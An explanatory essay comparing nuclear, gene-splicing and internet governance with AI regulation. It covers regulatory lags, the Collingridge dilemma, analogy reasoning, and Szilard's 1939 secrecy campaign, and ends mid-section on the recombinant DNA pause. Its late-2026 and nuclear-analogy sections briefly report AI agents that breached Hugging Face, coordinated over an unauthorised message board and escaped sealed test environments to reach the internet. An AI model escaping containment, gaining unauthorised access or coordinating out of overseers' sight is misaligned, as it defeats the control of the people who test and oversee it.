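# Nuclear, Biotechnology and Internet Governance as Historical Guides for Governing AI

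## Nuclear weapons, gene splicing and the internet: what is being compared with AI

People who argue about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to nuclear energy, gene splicing or the internet. Each comparison is used to argue for a different policy. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The IAEA promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Other people want to pause some AI research, much as biologists suspended certain genetic experiments in the 1970s, and still others want AI to stay as open as the early internet. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study by Michael Vermeer (2024) for the research organisation RAND,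 traces all three positions.

### The question from *Contact*

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opens with a scene from the 1997 film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An international panel asks an astronomer who hopes to represent humanity before an alien civilisation what she would ask the aliens if she had only one question. She says she would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei writes that humanity is about to acquire almost unimaginable power, and that it is unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle it.

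Amodei's "powerful AI" would be more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work unsupervised for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He fears AI systems with hostile aims of their own, terrorists who use them, states or companies that seize power with them, mass unemployment, and side effects that nobody can yet list. He considers a halt untenable because rivals would carry on, and prefers limited rules at home while democracies deny advanced chips to autocracies. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, takes the essay seriously but advises some scepticism because Amodei sells the technology he is warning about.

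Sagan used the phrase before the film and the novel, in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, to describe an age of nuclear arsenals, growing populations, scarce resources and environmental damage. Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations* dates the passage to 1978. He argued that a radio message from another civilisation would prove that a society can live through such a period, since the senders had done so, and that it might even contain instructions. Without such a message, he pointed out, humanity has information about only one civilisation, its own.

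No message has come, so the only available record is how human societies handled their earlier dangerous inventions. Technological adolescence here means a period in which a society's technical power has grown faster than its ability to control it. The term does not imply that societies have a fixed path to adulthood as children do, an idea critics reject.

### The four technologies

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Material that can sustain a chain reaction with neutrons of any speed is called fissile. It is hard to obtain because only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and plutonium has to be produced in a reactor. Most power stations run on uranium enriched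 to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers want around 90 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level. Enrichment is therefore dual-use, meaning it can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. It also involves physical material and equipment that inspectors can weigh and count.

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that biologists have assembled from different sources. Some enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences, and others join the pieces. A researcher can splice a gene from one species into a small ring of bacterial DNA and put the ring into a bacterium, which then copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses in 1972, and Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues got bacteria to copy spliced DNA in 1973. The method required a competent laboratory but no rare material. The early fear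 was that a modified microbe might escape and, unlike a spilled chemical, multiply.

The internet is a network of separately owned networks that exchange data by shared rules, or protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each small packet of data so that the networks can pass it along to its destination. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) numbers the packets, resends any that go missing and puts them back in order. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design in 1974. The protocols are open, meaning that anyone may read them and build equipment that uses them without a licence or fee. Engineers develop them through public memoranda called Requests for Comments, a practice that Vermeer contrasts with the closed and formal procedures of older telecommunications bodies.

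A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Developers train it to predict what comes next in text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. These chips are a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input that only a handful of companies can make. The finished weights are a file that a thief or the developer can copy and share as easily as any other file of that size, but whoever receives them still needs chips to run the model.

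AI therefore has one component that resembles enriched uranium and another that resembles published software. Vermeer concludes from his cases that governments find knowledge and code much harder to control than physical goods. He matches different kinds of AI system to different precedents. An international structure like the nuclear one might suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. He looks to genetic engineering for systems that are dangerous but widely accessible, and to the internet for low-risk ones. A system could move between these groups as the cost of building it falls.

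### How long the rules took

The table runs from the first technical capability to the first rules of consequence.

| Technology | First capability | Use in the world | Rules | Lag from first capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fission, 1938 | Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA, 1957; Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, 1970 | 19 years to the agency, 32 to the treaty |
| Biotechnology | Recombinant DNA, 1972–73 | Human insulin from engineered bacteria approved in the US, 1982 | Guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1976 | 3 to 4 years |
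| Internet | TCP/IP paper, 1974 | Commercial backbone, 1995 | US liability law, 1996; EU platform law, from 2022 | 22 years to the US law, 48 to the EU law |

When counted from first use, the lags shrink to 12 and 25 years for nuclear technology and to 1 and 27 years for the internet. The biotechnology rules came six years before the field's first drug.

These entries are not equally binding. The IAEA could inspect only where a state had agreed to it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, binds only those that join. The NIH Guidelines were conditions on research money, so they did not cover companies that took none. The American internet law of 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, is an odd "first rule" because it mainly shielded online services from liability for what their users post. The year of the EU's Digital Services Act,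 2022, is a better date for when large platforms came under broad duties concerning the content they carry. Counting domestic law also changes the nuclear figure considerably, because Congress put the American atomic programme under a civilian commission in 1946, a year after Hiroshima.

The number of parties who had to agree explains the lags better than the size of the danger does. Nuclear weapons were the most destructive of the three, yet their international rules took decades. A treaty needed the consent of rival states, whereas a single funding agency could write the NIH Guidelines, and the scientists concerned had asked for rules, most famously at their 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. Röhrlich also warns against the familiar story in which the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people who shaped the early nuclear order doubted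 that anyone could stop it, and the controls that emerged were the ones states would accept, which were not always the hardest to evade.

Measured in years, AI regulation came fairly quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, less than two years later. But AI changes so fast that years are a poor measure of regulatory delay. The gene-splicing methods that the NIH regulated in 1976 were recognisably those of 1973. By contrast, Amodei reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, that AI models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that takes three years to pass a bill may be regulating models that nobody uses any more.

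### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early and waiting both have drawbacks, a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is visible, firms have invested, users have built habits around the product, and it has a constituency to defend it. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Vermeer gives an example from the internet. If engineers had foreseen the scale of state censorship, they might have designed the system that turns site names into numerical addresses to make censorship harder. Changing that system now would be far more expensive.

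Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he recommended making reversible choices, keeping several technical options alive at once, and building systems that tolerate mistakes. He also preferred many small installations to a few huge ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, is close to the arrangement he advised against.

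Societies have controlled some technologies better than the strictest form of the Collingridge dilemma predicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes the knowledge a society needs from the capacity to act on it and examines where each was present. Regulators coped well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as smoke from a new kind of engine. They also did well with civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power, where accidents were hard to predict but engineers could build in several layers of protection and competent organisations ran a limited number of sites. This is evidence against Collingridge's preference for small units, because a few large facilities are easier to monitor, although they are harder to abandon. Risks from research itself, before any product existed, were also among the easier ones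 to control, and recombinant DNA in 1976 fits that description. The difficult cases were harms with newly discovered causes, harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. These include the social effects of the internet and much of AI, although AI's large data centres share one feature that made nuclear power manageable, a limited number of sites.

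Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why he changed his position. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety tests and left heavier regulation for later. He now considers the risks visible enough to justify mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block a model's release, as in aviation safety. If AI systems come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material, he expects to want even stricter rules. His January essay illustrates the other half of the dilemma. In it, he complains that even the simplest measures struggle to pass because trillions of dollars a year are at stake.

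### Five markers of institutional maturity

A count of years shows when a rule arrived and nothing about whether it worked. For that, the arrangements in the three histories need a common test. The measure below, institutional maturity, is this reference's own and not an established scale. It has five markers:

1. The rules bind everyone who matters. A code for grant-holders that leaves out companies falls short, and so does a treaty that the most worrying states have not joined.
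2. The overseers are independent of the people they oversee, in their funding, their appointments and their career prospects.
3. The overseers can inspect. They have the legal right and the technical means to look for themselves, and need not take a developer's or a government's word.
4. The overseers can punish, and the penalty outweighs what an offender gains.
5. The rules change with evidence. They tighten after an accident and loosen when a feared harm fails to appear.

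The last marker is the practical reply to Collingridge, since early ignorance does less harm when rules are easy to revise. An arrangement can meet a marker partly, or meet it for a while and then stop meeting it.

The markers measure the capacity to control a technology, not whether the control is wise. For two decades the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and reviewed their export. Those rules had legal force, but they also led technical standards to include weak ciphers, a practice Vermeer links to vulnerabilities found as late as 2023.

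### AI in late 2026

As of early December 2026, AI's risks are no longer guesswork, and most of the binding law is new or still pending. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, one of his company's models, proved that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. US federal safeguards are still largely voluntary, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States*, a guide to the emerging rules. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and yearly independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy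 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds no settled plan for AI among them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

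## How a past case becomes a lesson, and how to test the comparison

When Sam Altman cited the IAEA to the US Senate, he named a precedent and a policy. Several claims have to be true before the precedent supports the policy. Someone who wants a lesson from history first picks a past episode, the source case, and explains why it turned out as it did. From that explanation, they list the conditions the outcome depended on. They then check whether AI, the target case, meets those conditions before making a prediction.

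People often forecast from resemblances without explaining why the past case turned out as it did, so they can't tell which resemblances matter. For example, enriched uranium gives off radiation and computer chips do not. That difference matters if inspectors would rely on radiation detectors, but not if they would rely on purchase records.

### The gene-splicing pause, step by step

In 1974 a committee of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the hazards better. Paul Berg, quoted by Vermeer, recalled that university and industrial laboratories everywhere complied. In 1975 participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that research should resume under restrictions. This is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants AI developers to stop voluntarily.

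Vermeer argues that the pause held because the researchers were a small community who shared norms and agreed that the risks were real. Their question was narrow and technical, and they trusted the National Academy of Sciences to coordinate a response. Other explanations fit the same facts. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974, so waiting cost little money, and everyone understood that the pause was temporary.

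A later episode in the same field helps to assess these explanations. By the mid-2010s, new editing tools allowed scientists to alter human embryos in ways that future generations would inherit, and researchers again called for a moratorium. In 2018 a Chinese scientist nevertheless announced he had created the first gene-edited babies. When prominent scientists renewed the call in 2019, many of their colleagues opposed it. By then more people had a stake, commercial interests were larger, and the argument was about ethics as well as safety. The contrast suggests that such conditions matter, but it cannot show which mattered most, because they all changed together.

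Frontier AI partly meets one of the conditions, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. It is far from meeting the condition that waiting should cost little, given the trillions of dollars a year that Amodei describes. In 2024, Vermeer saw no agreement about the danger comparable to the biologists' consensus. He adds that many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments ignored it themselves.

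The prediction is that a general, voluntary halt to AI research would not hold. Vermeer reaches the same conclusion, but thinks a serious incident could change the outcome by producing a consensus. He already knew what had happened to the 2023 letter when he wrote, so it is not independent evidence for his explanation. A forecast made in advance would be a better test. For instance, the same conditions imply that a pause is more likely to work if it covers one well-defined danger and a few developers.

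### Vaccines in 1976 and Vietnam in 1965

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advised officials to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they presumed, and then to list the similarities and differences between the present and any past case that came to mind.

One of Neustadt and May's examples is the American swine flu programme of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey had died of a virus that resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December. No pandemic came, and some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Beforehand, an adviser named Russell Alexander had asked what new evidence would make the government change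 its plan, but nobody had pursued the question. Neustadt and May wanted officials to ask it routinely. A supporter of an IAEA for AI might answer that he would change his mind if someone showed that dangerous models could be trained on ordinary computers, since inspectors would then have no special equipment to count.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined why President Lyndon Johnson's administration sent ground troops to Vietnam in 1965 and preferred gradual bombing to heavier attacks. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where American forces had driven back an invasion from the north but had also drawn China into the war. Khong argues that this comparison explains Johnson's particular choice because it favoured both intervention and restraint. George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954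 was a closer match, but he lost the argument. Khong explains such mistakes with psychological research on how people tend to choose precedents by surface likeness and then discount evidence against them.

### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer's RAND study systematically compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on features that affect how well governments can control them.

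| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security | Dual-use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some of the entries depend on what Vermeer counts as part of each case. Genetic engineering gets a "no" for dual use because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject and describes biotechnology policy as it stood at the time of Asilomar. The internet gets a "no" for risk because its early developers foresaw no serious danger to human safety or national security, which fits Collingridge's point that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on.

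AI has no row in the table because Vermeer regards it as a group of technologies with different costs and uses. Training a frontier model matches nuclear technology on all four answers, since it carries security risks, is dual-use, has high barriers to entry and requires chips that governments can control. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, the barriers fall and governments have much less physical equipment to control, so the same model looks more like encryption. American export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption algorithms and software, and the constitutional protection of free speech put the controls' legal basis in doubt.

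Vermeer attaches conditions to all his recommendations. He would consider an international structure like the nuclear one only if governments agreed about the risks, and he doubts that speculative dangers can produce such agreement. The structure would also have to assure other countries that they could share in the benefits without building their own AI industries. If people could build dangerous models cheaply on general-purpose computers, he thinks aggressive controls might backfire by setting national security against economic strength. In that case, he would rely on organisations that researchers and companies already trust, such as the National Academies, to turn shared norms into guidelines.

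These conclusions are sensible, but they don't resolve the main disagreement about AI, which is over how dangerous it is and how expensive dangerous systems will remain. A reader has to answer both questions before using Vermeer's scheme to choose a precedent.

### What 43 nuclear comparisons were for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, asks what scholars use the nuclear comparison for. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or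 only proposed extending existing treaties or law to particular AI applications. The final set contained 43 works.

Hatz sorts the literature into four problem areas. Some works deal with the early years of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and infers that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the belief that secrecy will keep them far ahead. Works on international security and strategy often borrow theories of arms races. Stafford and colleagues combined such a theory with a model of patent races and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Writers on international institutions mostly discuss the IAEA, and many advise against simply copying it. The newest area is domestic safety regulation,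 where writers look to nuclear power and aviation for practices such as requiring developers to show that a risk is below a set threshold.

Critics object that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for such comparisons to be useful, because AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and built by private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can be useful without close similarity. It supplies concepts for describing competition between states and provides warnings about what will not work. It also widens the range of options people are willing to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered placing all dangerous nuclear activity under an international monopoly.

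This answers the critics better for some functions than for others. The objection is weakest against concepts. Whether a model of an arms race is sound depends on its own assumptions, so a theorist can apply it to AI without claiming that 2026 resembles 1950. But then the nuclear past provides no evidence that the model is right about AI.

Some warnings depend on a similarity between cases as much as recommendations do. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals will also reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. That follows only if today's rivals would react as the Soviet Union did, and for similar reasons. Hatz has a stronger basis for warnings that rest on a difference between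 cases. If IAEA inspections work because nuclear material is tangible and countable, then inspections of software will probably need another method. This argument still requires a correct account of why the inspections work.

The last function doesn't require the past case to be similar to AI, so it cannot show whether an option would succeed. It can also bring options into the debate that advocates of control would not want. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI before anyone else.

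Hatz's defence therefore succeeds against anyone who wants to discard nuclear history altogether. It does not support proposals to copy a nuclear institution for AI, and she does not claim that it does. Her selection rules also favour the defence somewhat, because scholars who used the analogy in detail will have found uses for it. Reviewing their work cannot show how often the analogy misleads people who use it casually.

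### The argument over the nuclear analogy in 2026

In September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published an essay arguing against using nuclear governance as a template for AI. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* gives its argument in Russian, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises it in Romanian. The essay repeats the familiar differences between nuclear weapons and AI, and adds that no AI event has turned fear into political action as Hiroshima did. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised internet access, but these incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage.

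Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might soon have them. Admirers of the nuclear order cite this contrast, but the more original part of the essay gives much of the credit to causes other than treaties and inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after their transitions to democracy. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have nuclear weapons and acquired them.

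This objection raises a problem that Hatz's reply leaves open, because even a warning or a concept can mislead if people have the history wrong. If American pressure did more than treaties and inspections to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, the nuclear record is a lesson about powerful states and offers less support for an AI inspectorate. But the two causes are hard to separate. A treaty gave Washington a standard that it could press other governments to meet, and inspections produced evidence of who had broken it. The essay is also open to its own criticism, because its claim that the bombing of Hiroshima turned fear into action comes close to the story that Röhrlich warns against. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the bombing.

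Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts only part of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. She agrees that it draws attention to the danger of concentrating huge decisions in a few hands. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies decide which models to release. But she points out that voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors and shareholders.

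Gibbons also compares safety practice. The US military uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, but AI companies make money by distributing their models widely and quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and they got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. Gibbons concludes that surety will be much harder to achieve for AI than for warheads, and she calls for stricter test environments and possibly delayed releases. Her essay supports Hatz in one respect, because she draws these recommendations from the differences between nuclear weapons and AI.

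Defenders of the comparison mostly make modest claims for it. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2024) recommends nuclear history because it is the most recent case in which scientists and strategists tried to manage a technology that could kill millions and perhaps end humanity. This makes the history relevant, but it doesn't show that AI resembles nuclear weapons. A paper by OpenAI on international security suggests that the first years of the Cold War may be the closest analogue, because several powerful new technologies changed how governments thought about security in those years.

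In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth considers two games from game theory as models for the AI race. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. Players who meet repeatedly can still settle into a stable pattern, which Kluth sees in Cold War deterrence. He thinks AI is changing too fast for such stability, so he prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and crash if neither swerves. Kluth bases this choice on his judgement of the current AI race rather than on the Cold War.

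People who agree on a nuclear comparison can still draw on different parts of nuclear history. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares AI to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, and rejects the comparison with the immediate effects of an attack. It warns that equating AI with sudden nuclear destruction encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) emphasize domestic policy, which they consider harder and more urgent than designing an international framework for AI.

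Gibbons claims in her subtitle that nuclear analogies "are steering AI policy off course". She has good evidence that officials use the language: Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But this does not show that the language changes what anyone supports, since a politician who already wants to race may choose the metaphor afterwards. Khong dealt with this problem by studying what officials said in private and which options they rejected. To test the effect on the public, researchers could randomly assign people to read about AI as a new atomic bomb, as a new internet or without any comparison, and then ask them all about the same policies. Hatz describes no such experiment among her 43 works. Gibbons and the *Foreign Affairs* essay make plausible claims about the analogy's political effect, but neither offers such an experiment,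 and the effect remains unmeasured.

### One history and no control group

Some difficulties remain even with better reasoning. Vermeer quotes the researcher Matthijs Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". One difficulty is that each technology has only one history, and Hatz quotes Zaidi and Dafoe on this "n=1" problem. Vermeer's table compares four technologies on four yes-or-no features, which can combine in 16 ways, so the table covers at most four of the combinations. If nuclear governance succeeded, four cases are too few to show whether the high cost of entry or the physical material was responsible.

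No one can observe what would have happened without a past arrangement. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons, but his figure does not measure what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The gap between that figure and today's nine therefore cannot count as the treaty's effect. Historians can narrow the uncertainty by examining why individual governments gave up their programmes, as the *Foreign Affairs* essay does, but they can still only estimate the effect.

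The choice of source cases also affects the result. Vermeer picked his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance. That is reasonable for a study meant to inform a current debate, but it favours famous cases, and forgotten failures may be just as informative.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards against nuclear war were good. Suppose the risk was the same every year. If it was 0.1 per cent, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war was about 92 per cent. If it was ten times higher, at 1 per cent, the chance was still about 44 per cent. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk. It may deserve even less weight, because a large enough war would have left no historians, so any historian looking back would find that no such war had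 happened, whatever the odds had been. Near misses are more informative. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and Minval Politika lists this among several episodes that could easily have ended in nuclear use.

### Does maturity follow adolescence?

The phrase "technological adolescence" is itself an analogy, comparing a civilisation to a growing person. People expect teenagers to become adults because they have seen so many do it. For civilisations there is only one case, as Sagan acknowledged, and it is unfinished. A body also matures largely without anyone deciding that it should, whereas institutions have to be negotiated, and a later generation can abandon them or let them weaken. In genetic research, for example, biologists everywhere observed the 1974 pause, but their successors, with decades more experience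 of governing the field, could not agree on whether to pause embryo editing.

Comparing humanity to a teenager treats states and companies with conflicting interests as one person, which leaves out the question of who would control whom. Comparisons between societies and children have also been used to justify domination. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill excluded what he called backward societies from his principle of liberty because he considered them to be in their childhood, and he accepted despotism as a legitimate way to govern them if it aimed at their improvement. A country that withheld AI from others because it judged them too immature would be making a similar argument.

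## Voluntary pauses and secrecy among scientists

Scientists can try to control a dangerous technology without any law, by agreeing among themselves to stop certain experiments or keep the results private. Physicists tried to organise secrecy about nuclear fission in 1939, and biologists have called for several moratoriums, or temporary halts, since 1974. Some of these efforts held and others collapsed. The heads of the largest AI companies now say they want to slow down too.

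### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that neutrons might set off a nuclear chain reaction. He patented the idea the next year and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article in *Physics Today*, the leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Szilard predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late, which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

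News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about it, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work, so he thought it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume that it would work.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. He raised the possibility of bombs and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own uranium experiments but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released, and nobody had yet published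 that number.

Szilard set out to keep results on nuclear fission secret. German troops had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's papers because his colleagues wanted to. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could hide such results from military experts.

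Joliot-Curie's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard cabled back that the report concerned a different, harmless effect. Joliot-Curie published anyway. He believed in open science, and he thought nuclear power would come much sooner than a bomb. Being first would also help him raise money to develop nuclear power. His group also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that only two émigrés on the fringes of Columbia were promoting, as far as they knew. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more plausible to them.

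The Paris group published its estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

### The censorship committee of 1940

Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and went on persuading others one at a time. At his urging, a senior Columbia physicist asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The measurement meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on turning uranium into a new element, plutonium, in a reactor. Turner had described the easiest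 route to a bomb without realising it.

The US government left censorship to the physicists. In June 1940 two Berkeley scientists published the first step on Turner's route because they had not seen its connection to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up a screening system through a National Academy of Sciences committee. Journal editors agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones among a few researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium that December and submitted its results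 to the *Physical Review*, which did not print them until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he did not need anyone in Paris to agree. He also held an official position, and nearly every paper passed through a few journals. The timing helped too, because Germany was overrunning France as he wrote to the editors. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

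### What the secrecy achieved

For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, Katja Grace examined Szilard's record. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Weart gives secrecy more credit. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough. Weart writes that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published his measurement.

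*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that withholding research made much difference. Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. German scientists independently worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, soon after Turner withheld his paper. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of one another in early 1939, which suggests that the possibility would not have stayed hidden for long even if the Paris scientists had kept silent. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that America was building a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals.

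The case that Szilard succeeded rests on a possible delay to a German bomb programme that was failing anyway. He also asked for less than a pause, since scientists withheld their papers but continued their experiments. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein had alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and many of the scientists who later worked on one wanted to have it before Germany did. The secrecy of 1940 protected their lead. An AI company that stops publishing its methods may likewise slow its rivals without slowing its own work.

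### The recombinant DNA pause, 1973–75

Biologists went further and stopped doing the experiments. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that Boyer and Cohen had a simple way to copy spliced DNA in bacteria. The scientists at the conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy gave the task to Berg.

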